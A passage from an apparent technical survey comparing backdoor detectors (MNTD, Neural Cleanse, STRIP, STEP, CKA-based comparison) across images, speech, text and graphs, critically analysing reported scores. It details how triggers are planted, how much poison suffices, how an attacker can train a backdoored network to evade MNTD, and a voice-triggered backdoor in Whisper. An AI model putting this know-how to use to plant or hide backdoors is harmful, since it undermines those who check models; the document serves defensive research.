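| Meter readings, blended | 100.0 | 100.0 | – | ≤50 | 93.5 | ≤50 |
| Film reviews, inserted | 89.2 | ≤50 | – | – | 88.3 | 95.7 |

MNTD averaged 97 and was the only method that did well on every kind of data. It did better on speech than on CIFAR-10, whereas MDTD did worse on speech than on most image datasets. The two detectors perform different tasks, but this suggests that speech isn't inherently harder than images.

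The column for clean examples only gives results for a version of MNTD that learns what clean networks look like and flags anything different. It nearly matched the full version on meter readings but did no better than guessing on film reviews. Xu and colleagues do not explain the difference. In most of the tests, much of the full version's performance came from training on backdoored examples as well.

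Neural Cleanse needs inputs of a fixed size, and it did well on speech, where every recording lasts one second. Its results on CIFAR-10 were close to guessing, possibly because the CIFAR-10 networks were poor classifiers. In a network that misclassifies 39% of clean images, small changes may well be enough to push inputs into some classes even without a backdoor. The outlier test in Neural Cleanse can't be used on the meter readings or film reviews, which have only two classes each.

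Spectral signatures beat MNTD on film reviews, but they need the attacker's training data, which a person who has downloaded a model rarely has. Xu and colleagues warn that the comparison is unfair because STRIP and spectral signatures weren't designed to judge whole networks. They scored each network by averaging each method's scores over the training set. If 5% of the examples are poisoned, a method could detect every one and the average might hardly change. The low scores therefore don't show that these methods fail at the tasks they were designed for.

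### The cost of a new task

MNTD can be applied to new kinds of data, but the defender has to train a new detector for each task, which includes training new shadow models, usually 4,096. A query for digit networks is a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, which a speech network can't take as input. Even when two tasks share an input format, a detector trained for one won't work on the other, because its meta-classifier learned from the first task's outputs.

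On MNIST, each shadow model took about 12 seconds to train on one graphics card, and the meta-classifier took 125 seconds. Training all the shadow models and the meta-classifier took about 14 hours. Checking a suspect network then took less than 3 milliseconds. Neural Cleanse needs no preparation but took 57 seconds per network, so MNTD saves time only for someone who checks more than about 860 MNIST networks. A website that distributes models might check that many, but someone who has downloaded a single model would hardly benefit.

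MNIST networks are also tiny, so they train quickly. If a shadow model took an hour to train, training 4,096 of them on one graphics card would take more than five months. Xu and colleagues found that 128 clean and 128 backdoored shadow models gave good results on digits and CIFAR-10, which would require much less computation at some loss of accuracy.

### Triggers and networks the detector has not seen

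A detector that learns from examples might recognise only attacks like those in its training set. Xu and colleagues tested this with five larger trigger shapes, including an apple, a heart and a diagonal line. The AUC was 96.7 to 99.9 on digits and 89.4 to 97.6 on CIFAR-10, similar to the earlier results.

They also tried triggers made of several separate pieces, which the formula never produced in training. The AUC was 97.0 on CIFAR-10 and 94.3 on film reviews, both higher than in the main tests, but on speech it fell from over 99.8 to 93.2. (The speech trigger is hard to reconstruct. Xu and colleagues describe it as changing the first quarter of a second, the middle half and the last quarter, which together make up the entire recording.)

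In one attack, the trigger made the network label each class as the next one. MNTD scored at least 98.6 against this attack on digits, CIFAR-10 and meter readings. Neural Cleanse was close to guessing on the two image tasks, as expected, because it looks for a single target class. MNTD also scored between 92.8 and 100 on image networks whose backdoors were added by retraining a finished network, or stayed inactive until the user adapted the network to a new task. These last two attacks rarely worked outside images, so there is no comparable result for speech.

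The detector did worse on network designs it hadn't been trained on. Xu and colleagues used six designs for telling dogs from cats, training the detector on five and testing it on the sixth. The AUC ranged from 81.3 to 89.8, depending on which design was left out. Each figure comes from only 16 clean and 16 backdoored networks, so the differences between designs may be due to chance. The defender also had only 64 shadow models per design, fewer than usual, which may explain part of the drop.

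The defender's data can come from a different source than the attacker's. The AUC on MNIST stayed above 98.8 when the shadow models were trained on a different collection of handwritten digits. For CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues picked ten roughly matching classes from another image collection, using camels in place of horses and rockets in place of aeroplanes. The AUC fell from 92.0 to 83.4 for inserted triggers and from 95.5 to 93.8 for blended ones.

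### An attacker who has a copy of the detector

An attacker who has the queries and the meta-classifier can defeat MNTD completely. The attacker trains the backdoored network to minimise

L_train + λ · L_mal

where L_train is the usual training error, L_mal is the suspicion score that MNTD gives the network, and λ sets the balance between them. With λ = 1, the backdoored networks always evaded detection, and they lost almost nothing in accuracy or attack success rate.

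Xu and colleagues respond by giving the meta-classifier random weights that the defender keeps secret and can redraw for each check. Training then adjusts only the queries. The defender can reuse the shadow models, so a new draw takes fairly little compute. The attacker can still train the network to evade a randomly drawn meta-classifier, but the defender's will have different weights.

| Data and trigger | Random version, no evasion | Random version, evasion |
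|---|---|---|
| Digits, inserted | 99.4 | 88.5 |
| Digits, blended | 99.5 | 81.9 |
| CIFAR-10, inserted | 97.0 | 94.8 |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 84.4 | 75.6 |
| Speech, inserted | 96.6 | 88.9 |
| Speech, blended | 91.9 | 90.5 |
| Meter readings, inserted | 99.9 | 97.3 |
| Meter readings, blended | 100.0 | 88.8 |
| Film reviews, inserted | 96.8 | 94.8 |

The average score falls from 96 to 89, so the attacker is still far from evading detection completely. Xu and colleagues add that evasion sometimes made detection easier, but this is true only in comparison with the ordinary version of MNTD, since all nine scores for the random version fell. They also tested an attacker who trained against a single random meta-classifier. An attacker who trained against many at once might find weaknesses that most of them share.

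### What the TrojAI contests covered

MNTD's user has to make every example network. In the TrojAI contests, part of a programme that the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) announced in 2019, the organisers made the examples and gave some to the competing teams. The National Institute of Standards and Technology then ran the teams' software on networks the teams could not see and published the scores.

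The programme's networks came in 27 collections. About 40% worked on images, including those that locate several objects in a picture, and 37% worked on text. Another 13% did cybersecurity tasks, such as recognising malware. The remaining 10% controlled agents in simulated worlds. In one world, an agent normally crosses a grid to reach a green square, but walks into lava when the trigger alters what it sees.

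The programme had no audio or graph round. Its web page, IARPA's *TrojAI*, lists audio among the areas where backdoors can occur, but not among those the programme would test. Reese and colleagues' final report lists audio and speech among the gaps for later research and doesn't mention graphs there. The networks in the malware rounds received lists of document properties, app permissions or raw bytes, though they could have received graphs, as in Rajabi and colleagues' work on Windows programs. One design treated the first 784 bytes of network traffic as a picture of 28 by 28 pixels.

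### Detectors that read only the weights

Several TrojAI teams built detectors that never run the suspect network. The detectors compute statistics from its weights and pass them to a classifier trained on networks known to be clean or backdoored. Since this requires no input data, it shouldn't directly matter whether the network takes pictures, text or sound.

A team at the International Computer Science Institute computed simple statistics of the weights, such as the maximum, average and spread, for each layer or parts of a layer. It also computed singular values, which describe how strongly a layer stretches its input in different directions. The team then trained a standard classifier, such as a random forest, to identify combinations of these values that suggested a backdoor.

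Another method applies logistic regression directly to selected weights. One difficulty is that the neurons in a hidden layer have no natural order. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections changes where the weights are stored but not the function the network computes. The nodes of a graph cause the same difficulty. One remedy is to sort the weights in each layer by size before comparing networks.

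When every network had been trained from its own random start, sorting raised the AUC from 54 to 87 on digits, from 71 to 100 on CIFAR-10 and from 44 to 90 on traffic signs. On TrojAI's image networks, which started from shared, publicly available models, sorting lowered the AUC from 100 to 80 for one design and from 98 to 81 for another. Networks that start from the same model probably keep their neurons in much the same order, so sorting throws away useful information about position. A defender would need to know how the suspect network was initialized to decide whether to sort.

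A method from the University of California, San Diego needs hardly any examples. In many networks the last features before the output can't be negative, so a backdoor tends to create large positive weights leading to the target class. The method adds up the weights for each class and uses a standard statistical test to check whether one sum is an outlier. This should work for any kind of input, but only for triggers that move all classes to one target. Like Neural Cleanse, it can't find an outlier among two classes.

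### Reading weights or searching for triggers

The other main approach in TrojAI was to search for a trigger, as Neural Cleanse does. The next table gives AUCs for rounds with a result from at least one of the two weight-based methods. The last column shows the best result among the three trigger-search teams that Reese and colleagues list.

| Task | Weight statistics | Logistic regression on weights | Trigger search |
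|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images (2022) | – | 99 | 86 |
| Locating objects (2022) | – | 96 | 96 |
| Locating objects (2023) | 75 | 52 | 93 |
| Answering questions about a text | 95 | 97 | – |
| Agent avoiding a line of lava | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Agent avoiding scattered lava | 95 | 89 | 100 |
| Malware in PDF files | 99 | – | – |
| Malware in Android apps | 99 | – | 99 |
| Malware in network traffic | 72 | – | 71 |

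Weight-based methods worked on text, agents and some malware, so the type of input seems to matter less than the network itself. The PDF and Android networks were small and simple, while the traffic networks used much larger architectures designed for images, and both approaches did poorly on the traffic networks. In a separate test that held the data and trigger type fixed, weight analysis became less accurate as networks grew. A large network has many weights that its task doesn't need, and a backdoor can spread across them in changes too small to stand out.

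Trigger searches worked better on large networks, and Reese and colleagues consider them arguably the most successful approach in the contests. Two trigger-inversion teams scored 100 on a round of large language models, though with only 12 hidden models to classify. But a search has to be rebuilt for each kind of input, takes far more computing time and usually assumes that the trigger is small and consistent.

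The high scores for weight analysis depended on the examples the organisers supplied. For the PDF round, teams received 120 networks, some clean and some backdoored, made in the same way as the hidden ones. Someone checking a downloaded speech model would have to build a similar collection, much as MNTD's user does. In later rounds, the organisers released fewer examples, sometimes just one clean and one backdoored network, to encourage methods that need less preparation.

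### Comparing models from two suppliers

A second model can replace thousands of examples. In *Lie Detector*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) consider a user who pays two independent companies to each train a model for the same task. Either company may have planted a backdoor. If only one has, the two models should process the trigger very differently.

To measure the difference, Wang, Liang and colleagues feed n inputs to both models and record the features that each computes at a chosen layer. For each model, they build a table K of n rows and n columns, which shows how similar the model's features are for every pair of inputs. They then compute the centred kernel alignment (CKA) of the two tables:

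CKA = tr(K₁K₂) / √( ‖K₁‖² · ‖K₂‖² )

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. A CKA of 1 means that both models see the same pattern of similarities among the inputs. The models can have different designs and different numbers of features, because both tables have n rows and n columns regardless. At the fourth layer of one image network, the CKA was 0.87 for clean models and 0.43 when a backdoor was involved. At the first layer, the values were 0.97 and 0.95, so the choice of layer matters.

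Like Neural Cleanse, the detector searches for a mask and a pattern, but it looks for a small change that both disturbs a model's output and lowers the CKA. (The printed formula would raise the CKA, but the text makes clear that the search should lower it.) The search can also find weak spots that nobody planted, so the detector trains each model a little further on clean data and tries the suspected trigger again. If the trigger's success rate drops by more than 20 percentage points, the detector reports a backdoor. In six tests, the search alone wrongly flagged between 10% and 30% of clean models, and the extra check reduced this to zero.

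On ordinary image classifiers, the detector's reported success rate was 97.5% to 100%, with at most 5% false positives. On CLIP, which matches images with captions, it was 90% to 100%, also with at most 5% false positives. On LLaVA, which answers questions about images, it was 90% to 95%, with up to 10% false positives, while the best competing method's rate was 80% to 85%. Some of these percentages must be averages over repeated runs, because 97.5% of 20 models would be 19.5.

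These figures come from an early version of the paper. In the conference version, Wang, Liang and colleagues report average gains over the best earlier methods of 4.4% for ordinary classifiers, 1.7% for models such as CLIP and 10.6% for models such as LLaVA. The researchers again used some of the earlier methods for tasks they weren't designed for. TED, for example, was designed to check inputs, and its adapted version detected only 10% of the backdoored LLaVA models.

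Wang, Liang and colleagues call the method unified because it covers different ways of training a model, but all their tests used images, alone or with text. CKA could compare two speech networks or two graph networks, but the search needs a mask and a pattern that suit the input, which is difficult for graphs.

The threat model also makes the user's job easier by assuming that the companies don't know about the detector, so there is no test like the one that defeated the original MNTD. A company that did know could try to plant a backdoor that survives further training, and Reese and colleagues note that even the first image backdoors could persist when someone adapted the network to a new task. The comparison may also reveal little if the data the user gave both companies was already poisoned, because both models would then learn the same trigger.

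## Benchmarks that repeat the same attacks and defences on several kinds of data

In most of the comparisons so far, the designers of a detector also chose the attacks and ran the competing methods. Benchmarks offer a check on this, because their builders usually have no detector of their own to promote and run every method under the same conditions. BackdoorMBTI, by Yu and colleagues, has 17 attacks and seven defences. It covers images, text and audio, but not graphs. A study led from Delft University of Technology includes graphs but measures only how well attacks work.

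### Detection scores in BackdoorMBTI

Only two of the seven defences in BackdoorMBTI, STRIP and activation clustering, pick out individual triggered examples, so the benchmark's evidence on detection comes from them alone. Most of the others listed under *Defenses* try to repair a network or train a clean one from poisoned data.

Yu and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data in each test. They used only four of the toolkit's image attacks and ran the detectors on normal data, noisy data and data with some wrong labels. The table gives the F1 scores on normal data, in percent.

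| Data | STRIP | Activation clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Images, three attacks | 42–50 | 14–16 |
| Images, SSBA | 12 | 14–16 |
| Text | 27–32 | 14–16 |
| Audio | 15–17 | 14–16 |

SSBA is the invisible, input-specific attack called ISSBA earlier. STRIP's low score on SSBA is expected, because STRIP assumes that a trigger keeps working when the rest of the input changes. Its low scores on audio are harder to explain, because all four audio attacks use fixed triggers.

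### What a detector would score by chance

An F1 of 15% sounds poor, but the number means little without knowing what guessing would achieve. Suppose a detector flags a random share q of all inputs. Its recall is q, and its precision is 10%, because one input in ten has a trigger. Its score is then

F1 = 2 · 0.1 · q / (0.1 + q)

A detector that cannot tell triggered inputs from clean ones scores higher on average the more inputs it flags, reaching 18% when it flags everything. A score clearly above 18% is therefore evidence that the detector can tell them apart. STRIP scores clearly above 18% on text and on three of the image attacks, but not on SSBA or audio. Activation clustering does not score clearly above 18% in any of the tests.

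A score below 18% doesn't prove that a detector is guessing. One that caught 9% of triggered inputs and flagged 1% of clean ones would score only 15%, although half its alarms would be real. To rule this out, we need the false positive rate, which follows from the accuracy A and the true positive rate:

FPR = 1 − (A − 0.1 · TPR) / 0.9

On audio, STRIP flagged clean recordings about as often as triggered ones, as random guessing would. The formula for random flagging then implies that it flagged about 30% of all recordings where it scored 15%, and more than half where it scored 17%.

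Activation clustering's scores are what someone would get by flagging between a quarter and two fifths of the examples at random, although Yu and colleagues call the method promising. The amount of poison may be one reason. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes, so poisoning 10% of the collection adds about 5,000 images to the target class, making roughly half of that class poisoned. Activation clustering tends to split a clean class into two clusters of similar size, so a user who judges by cluster size would see nothing wrong.

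That can't be the whole explanation, because the method scored no better on text. With two equal classes, the same 10% would make up less than a fifth of the target class, so the smaller cluster should be easier to recognise as poison. Flagging the smaller cluster in every class, clean or not, would produce similar scores. These results are no evidence that activation clustering works across different kinds of data, at least as the toolkit applies it.

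### One trigger, two very different scores

STRIP scored 17% on ultrasonic triggers with normal data, which is about as good as guessing, and 76% when some of the training labels were wrong. Mislabelled data should make detection harder, if it has any effect. If STRIP flagged 5% of clean recordings, a score of 76% would mean that it caught about 89% of the triggered ones.

The wrong labels may have helped by making the network less confident. STRIP flags inputs whose predicted label stays confident after mixing, and a network trained on clean labels may make confident predictions for nearly every input. Some wrong labels would lower its confidence on ordinary speech but leave the link between trigger and target class intact, so triggered recordings would stand out. The difference may also be due to chance variation in how the two networks trained. Repeating the test from several random starts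 would help to separate these explanations.

### Defences that failed for technical reasons

Some failures in the benchmark come from how a method was built and are weak evidence about whether its premise holds. Neural Cleanse, for example, could not run on the text and audio data because it needs inputs of a fixed size. For speech, a user could remove this obstacle by padding or cutting recordings to a common length, like the one-second commands in the MNTD tests.

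The toolkit's channel-pruning defence failed because the network lacked a suitable normalisation layer, which rescales the signals passing through a network. The defence uses the layer's weights to estimate how strongly each channel, or group of related features, can react to a small change in the input. It then removes the most sensitive channels, on the theory that a backdoor depends on them. Without such a layer, the defence can't estimate sensitivity, so it would also fail on an image network of the same design.

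Yu and colleagues have since extended the toolkit to video and to networks that learn by comparing examples. They also added two model-level detectors, MNTD and FreeEagle. The toolkit offers both for images only, although MNTD's designers had already used it on speech, text and electricity readings. The toolkit does not cover graphs, and its announced additions do not include them.

### The disagreement over STRIP on speech

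Yu and colleagues found that STRIP did no better than chance on the Speech Commands recordings. This contradicts Gao and colleagues, who tested STRIP on the same recordings. In their tests, at a false positive rate of 3%, STRIP missed 3.55% of the working triggers on one network and 5.45% on another.

The use of different measures doesn't explain this gap. If one recording in ten had a trigger, the miss rates Gao and colleagues reported would correspond to F1 scores of about 86% and 85%, so the gap is between F1 scores of roughly 85% and 16%.

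A badly set threshold is also not enough to explain STRIP's F1 of 15% on audio, which means that its ranking of the recordings had failed. Both teams' methods set the threshold from clean inputs, and the example in BackdoorMBTI's *Getting Started* aims for 5% false positives, though that example uses images and the audio runs may have had other settings. Even if the threshold were so loose that STRIP flagged 30% of clean recordings, it would catch every triggered recording as long as those still had the lowest scores, and its F1 would be 43%.

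The toolkit's example also makes only five mixed copies of each recording, while Gao and colleagues made 100. With fewer copies, the average depends more on which recordings are mixed in. However, Wang and colleagues used only ten when they compared STRIP with their own speech detector, and STRIP still did very well on some triggers, with an AUROC of 99.97% for a sine tone, 100% for natural sounds and 99.97% for an ultrasonic tone.

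This is the most useful evidence on the disagreement, because Wang and colleagues had no reason to favour a competing method. They also found that STRIP does struggle with some audio triggers. Its AUROC fell to 76.6% when the trigger was a change in the speaker's emotional tone and to 76.2% when it was the echo of a particular room. Those triggers alter the whole recording and may not survive mixing. Gao and colleagues tested only added noise, so their low miss rates don't show how well STRIP detects such triggers.

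The kind of trigger can't easily explain the low scores in BackdoorMBTI, though, since STRIP failed on an ultrasonic trigger there but succeeded on one in Wang and colleagues' tests. Unlike BackdoorMBTI, Wang and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training data, which may have made the triggers stronger, and used a network that recognised 251 speakers instead of spoken commands. Adding a second voice probably disrupts a speaker recogniser's predictions more than those of a network that only picks out a word, which would make clean recordings easier to tell apart from triggered ones.

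STRIP's results may also depend on which recordings it inspects. Gao and colleagues describe it as a detector for new inputs, but the toolkit's example runs it on the poisoned training set, which the network has already learned. The network may stay certain about a clean recording it has memorised even with another word added, and that recording would then look as suspicious as a triggered one.

The best single explanation seems to be an overconfident network. That would explain why clean and triggered recordings had similar scores, and why wrong labels helped on the ultrasonic trigger. It also fits the results of Gao and colleagues, whose networks were already so confident on mixed speech that the margin between clean and triggered recordings was small. A fault in the toolkit's audio code is still possible, but it would have to disappear when some labels are wrong. Until someone publishes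 the scores of individual recordings, the BackdoorMBTI results are weak evidence that STRIP fails on speech. Wang and colleagues' tests are better evidence that it works on fixed, added sounds and less well on other triggers.

### Which triggers are easy to plant

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Attacks in Various Domains* (2023), Koffas, Tajalli and colleagues varied the same few trigger properties on images, text, speech and graphs. They trained two network designs for each task and recorded the attack success rate and the loss of accuracy on clean inputs. They also tried clean-label attacks on every data type except graphs. In these attacks, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already belong to the target class.

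For images, the trigger was a square of random pixels, 4, 8 or 12 pixels wide, in one of four positions. The researchers added it to between 25 and 850 of 50,000 training images from CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothes. With two repeats of each combination, this took 768 experiments.

The text trigger was one to four unusual words, such as "trope" and "mythology", at the beginning, middle or end of a film review or news item. The speech trigger was a high-pitched tone of 7 kHz, lasting 20 to 80 milliseconds, in the same three positions.

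Koffas and colleagues attacked networks that classify whole graphs by inserting a trigger subgraph, which was either random or designed for each graph. They attacked networks that label single nodes by setting some of a node's features to a fixed value as the trigger. The table shows what made the ordinary attack, which changes labels, more successful.

| Data | Larger trigger | More poisoned examples | Position |
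|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Helped | Helped up to 300 images | Little effect |
| Text | Helped | Helped | End was best for one network |
| Speech | Helped | Helped | End was best for the LSTM |
| Whole graphs | Best at five nodes | Helped up to about 15% | Not defined |
| Single nodes | No clear effect | Generally helped | Chosen at random |

On both image collections, poisoning 300 images, or 0.6% of the training set, was enough for a 100% success rate. On speech, a convolutional network learned the tone almost perfectly from 100 recordings. The LSTM learned the tone better when it came at the end of the recording, possibly because many of the words are spoken in the second half.

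Graph attacks required poisoning a larger share of the training data. On AIDS, the collection of molecules, Koffas and colleagues poisoned 15% of the training graphs, but the training set was so small that this was only about 200 graphs, fewer than the 300 images. The random subgraph then worked on 96% to 98% of molecules. On TRIANGLES, a synthetic collection for counting triangles, it worked on 86% to 88% of graphs, even with 20% of the training graphs poisoned. The subgraphs designed for each graph worked on at least 98% of graphs in both collections, but on TRIANGLES they lowered clean accuracy by four to five percentage points.

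The network's design often mattered as much as the trigger. One text network averages its features over the whole passage, and no ordinary attack on it succeeded more than 80% of the time, probably because a few trigger words have limited influence on an average. When the attack targeted single nodes in a citation graph, it worked on 72% to 78% of nodes with one network design and 87% to 92% with another. Koffas and colleagues suggest that backdoors are easier to plant in networks that can memorise a small part of their training data.

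Clean-label attacks mostly failed on speech and clothing pictures but did better on CIFAR-10 and film reviews. In the news items, most words point strongly to a topic such as sport or business, so learning the trigger does little to help the network predict the correct label. A film review has fewer words that reveal its verdict, so the trigger can have more influence on what the network learns.

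### What this implies for detection

Koffas and colleagues conclude that attacks are similar enough across the four kinds of data to help researchers devise more general defences. That may be right, but they did not test any defences, and a trigger that is easy to plant may be easy or hard to detect depending on the detection method.

Enlarging a trigger should usually make it easier for MDTD and STRIP to catch, because both tend to miss weakly learned triggers. Larger triggers should usually be harder for Neural Cleanse to catch. Its limit on traffic signs is a square of 14 by 14 pixels, which is not much larger than the biggest square Koffas and colleagues used on images of the same size.

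Adding more poison strengthens an attack up to a point, but also leaves more evidence in the training set. In CIFAR-10, 300 poisoned images taken from other classes make up about 6% of the target class, and 850 make up about 15%. The condition for spectral signatures requires the clean and poisoned groups to be about 10 standard deviations apart with 300 poisoned images, but only 6.4 with 850. An attacker who already has a 100% success rate with 300 images therefore gains nothing by adding more, and makes the poison easier to find. A benchmark that always poisons 10% doesn't test attackers who use only as much poison as they need.

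The results on position show that an attacker can usually train a network to respond to a trigger in any fixed place the attacker chooses, but they don't show that the finished backdoor would respond to the same trigger elsewhere. This matters for detectors that move or cut out parts of an input.

Differences in attack success can distort comparisons of detectors across kinds of data. If a random subgraph works on 86% of graphs and a pixel pattern works on every image, a detector may do worse on graphs only because the backdoor is weaker. A fair comparison would first match the success rates, or at least report detection separately for the triggers that worked.

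### Newer benchmarks with graphs

*Bkd-FedGNN* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2025), the most extensive recent benchmark of graph backdoors, reports more than 8,000 tests on 13 datasets, all of them graphs. It covers federated learning, in which several participants train copies of a network on their own private data and a server combines the weights into a shared model. There were five participants, one of them an attacker in the standard setting.

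Most attacks on node labels succeeded more than 90% of the time on the attacker's own data. Success rates varied much more for attacks on whole graphs. A trigger subgraph placed among tightly connected nodes worked on about 82% of the attacker's graphs, while GTA, the attack used to test MDTD, worked on only about 14% when its trigger was placed at random. The backdoor also spread through the shared model to participants who had poisoned nothing, where attacks on whole graphs succeeded up to 62% of the time.

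GTA's poor result is surprising, because Koffas and colleagues found that a trigger designed for each graph worked better than a random one. Federated training may explain some of the difference, since the server averages the attacker's weights with those of four honest participants. But simpler triggers still worked after this averaging. A detector's result against GTA in one setting may therefore not hold in another, where the same attack produces a much weaker backdoor.

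The effect of trigger size also depended on the task. Larger trigger subgraphs helped the attack when classifying whole graphs for all three network designs, but when predicting node labels they helped with one design and hurt with the other two. The paper's takeaways don't fully match its detailed results. According to the takeaways, poisoning more data and designing triggers individually raise the success rate, but in the detailed results poisoning more data slightly lowered it for node labels, and fixed triggers did better on whole graphs.

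Liu and colleagues also tested defences, all of which are rules for combining the participants' weights, such as taking the median or discarding the set that differs most from the rest. These had limited success, and none of them checks an input or a finished model for a backdoor. Someone who downloads a single graph network can't use these rules, because they have only one set of weights.

No benchmark from 2025 or 2026 appears to run the same detectors on both graphs and another kind of data, so the MDTD tests remain the only direct comparison.

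## Detectors built for audio

STRIP catches most sounds that an attacker adds to a recording, but it is less reliable when the trigger changes the whole recording. Attackers have many such changes to choose from, because listeners are used to speech that varies with the speaker, their mood and the room. Researchers have designed a few detectors for these triggers. The most widely tested is STEP, by Wang and colleagues, which uses only the label that a network returns.

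### Ultrasonic tones and background sounds

*Can You Hear It?* (Koffas, Conti and colleagues, 2021) used a 21 kHz tone, above the human hearing limit of about 20 kHz, as a trigger for networks that recognise spoken commands. The attack success rate reached 100% with less than 1% of the training data poisoned.

The tone is a fixed sound that remains when a detector adds another recording, so it barely tests the survival premise, and Koffas and colleagues expected STRIP to work against it. The tone is also limited in practice because a recording can only hold frequencies below half its sampling rate. It therefore needs more than 42,000 measurements per second, while speech systems usually work with 16,000. When the researchers played the tone through loudspeakers to a phone app, it activated the backdoor only while nobody was speaking.

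Background sounds can serve as triggers without special equipment. *SpeechGuard* (Xin and Lv, 2026) used noises such as a whistle and had success rates between 99.5% and 100%. *Hidden in Plain Sound* (2024) applied the same idea to Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model. These triggers also tend to survive mixing. Ordinary recordings are full of background noise, so a detector can't treat a sound as suspicious just because it is unexpected. A passing car or a ringing phone might also set off the backdoor by accident.

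### Changes of style and voice

A style trigger changes how the whole recording sounds, for example its pitch, speed or echo. *Going In Style* (2022) used electric guitar effects as triggers, and its attacks succeeded up to 96% of the time. The assumption that a trigger survives mixing is less reliable for style triggers, because mixing in an unaltered recording dilutes the effect, much as blending disrupts a warped image.

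A style trigger can also be nearly invisible in an ordinary spectrogram. The trigger in *GDBack* delays some frequencies slightly relative to others and barely changes the energy of each. The attack worked on 94.7% to 99.7% of recordings across three speaker-recognition networks and two datasets. It also casts doubt on the shortcut premise, at least as Neural Cleanse tests it, because the target class had an index of 1.71, below the threshold of 2, and several other classes had similar or higher values.

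Attackers can also convert a recording into another person's voice. *You Are the Trigger* instead makes one person's natural voice the trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to alter the recording. The researchers trained transcription models to output "I am hacked" whenever they heard the actress Judi Dench. This worked on 90.2% of recordings of her that weren't used in training with a medium-sized Whisper model, and on 97.0% with Parakeet, a model from NVIDIA. For four other actors, the rate on Whisper was between 50% and 68%.

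When the trigger is a person's voice, separation in a speech network's features is weaker evidence of a backdoor, because recordings of one person may form a group even without one. A simple classifier could identify the target speaker from Whisper's internal features with about 98% accuracy, whether or not the attacker had first trained the model to distinguish speakers.

### How STEP works

STEP disturbs each recording in two ways and checks whether the network's label changes:

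1. It mixes the recording with other clean recordings, at three strengths and five times for each. This breaks up the meaning of the speech. The result is a list of three numbers, each giving the share of mixtures with a changed label.
2. It distorts the recording in 11 ways that leave the words and the speaker recognisable, such as adding noise or echo, removing high frequencies or changing the speed. The result is a list of 11 yes-or-no answers.
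3. Two one-class detectors, trained only on clean recordings, score how unusual each list is.
4. It rescales both scores to run from 0 to 1, combines them and flags the recording if the result is above a threshold.

If s_P is the score for the distortions, which preserve meaning, and s_B is the score for the mixtures, which break it, the combined score is

s = (1 − β) · s_P + β · s_B

with the weight

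β = (1/σ_B²) / (1/σ_P² + 1/σ_B²)

where σ_P² and σ_B² are the variances of the two scores among clean recordings. The steadier score gets more weight. If the standard deviation is 0.1 for the mixtures and 0.2 for the distortions, β is 0.8. Checking a recording takes 26 extra predictions.

Wang and colleagues expect the mixtures to expose triggers that dominate everything else, such as a fixed tone, and the distortions to expose fragile triggers. If distortion breaks the trigger, the label should return to the correct one, while clean speech should keep its label.

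### Results on seven attacks

The main tests used a speaker-recognition network. The table gives the AUROC as a percentage, with the equal error rate in brackets. TeCo is an image detector that checks how predictions hold up under different kinds of corruption, such as blur or noise.

| Trigger | Change to the recording | STEP | STRIP | TeCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SineTone | Added tone | 99.97 (0.5) | 99.97 (0.8) | 8.8 (90.8) |
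| Natural | Added environmental sound | 99.85 (0.3) | 100 (0.1) | 10.3 (88.1) |
| Ultrasonic | Added high tone | 100 (0.1) | 99.97 (0.5) | 85.4 (15.7) |
| PBSM | Raised pitch that hides a short sound | 97.3 (8.5) | 91.6 (14.5) | 16.4 (84.2) |
| EmoBack | Emotional tone of voice | 97.7 (6.8) | 76.6 (29.7) | 13.0 (86.5) |
| TrojanRoom | Echo of a particular room | 95.7 (7.5) | 76.2 (30.2) | 4.8 (95.6) |
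| JingleBack | Musical effects | 95.0 (8.1) | 88.4 (19.0) | 21.0 (78.8) |
| Average | | 97.9 (4.5) | 90.4 (13.5) | 22.8 (77.1) |

STEP is barely better than STRIP at detecting added sounds, and its advantage comes from the other four triggers. STEP does worst on JingleBack by AUROC and on PBSM by equal error rate. On PBSM, a threshold that makes the two error rates equal would catch 91.5% of triggered recordings and flag 8.5% of clean ones. If one recording in 1,000 had this trigger, about 1% of the flagged recordings would contain it.

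The trigger in the ultrasonic result may not have been ultrasonic. The original recordings have 16,000 measurements per second, so they can't contain anything above 8 kHz. To add a true ultrasonic tone, the researchers would have had to convert them to a higher rate first, as Koffas and colleagues did.

Each half of STEP compensates for weaknesses in the other. With mixtures alone, the AUROC was 57% on emotional tone and 58% on room echo, little better than guessing. With distortions alone, it was 94% on both. Mixtures did better on the added tone, at 99.8% compared with 89.5% for distortions. Combining the scores slightly raised the equal error rate for room echo, from 6.6% with distortions alone to 7.5%.

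With the same settings, STEP's average AUROC was 98.3% on a second speaker-recognition network and 97.5% on the original network design trained to recognise spoken commands. It fell to 92.6% on a convolutional network and 91.5% on a recurrent one, both trained on commands. STEP's equal error rate on the recurrent network was 11.7%, still better than MDTD's 82% detection with over 20% false positives on a similar task, though the triggers differed.

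In a test of speaker verification, which checks whether a voice matches a claimed identity, STEP had an AUROC of 99.8%, but the only trigger was a fixed tone. Wang and colleagues also played triggered speech in a meeting room and recorded it on three phones. STEP caught every recording in which the trigger still worked. But all 180 recordings contained triggers, so the test didn't measure how often STEP would flag clean speech played and recorded the same way.

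### Why the image detectors failed

Two more image detectors, SCALE-UP and NEO, did no better than guessing on any of the seven attacks. SCALE-UP multiplies the input values and checks whether the label stays the same. Many audio networks first adjust every recording to a standard loudness, which cancels the multiplication. The verification system did not make this adjustment, and SCALE-UP's AUROC on it was above 98%. SCALE-UP's failure in the main tests therefore had more to do with how the network prepared its input than with the input being audio.

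NEO hides one tenth of a second at a time and checks whether the prediction changes. Wang and colleagues point out that this can't remove a trigger that runs through the whole recording. That explains the failures on room echo, musical effects and emotional tone. It explains the failures on added tones and environmental sounds only if those sounds also lasted much longer than the hidden segment.

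TeCo's AUROC of 4.8% on room echo is far from guessing, and means that it ranked the recordings almost exactly backwards. Reversing the ranking would give 95.2%, about the same as STEP. So corrupting a recording does separate triggered speech from clean speech, but a user with only clean examples wouldn't know whether to reverse the ranking, and reversing it would ruin the result on the ultrasonic trigger.

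### Are the triggers really fragile?

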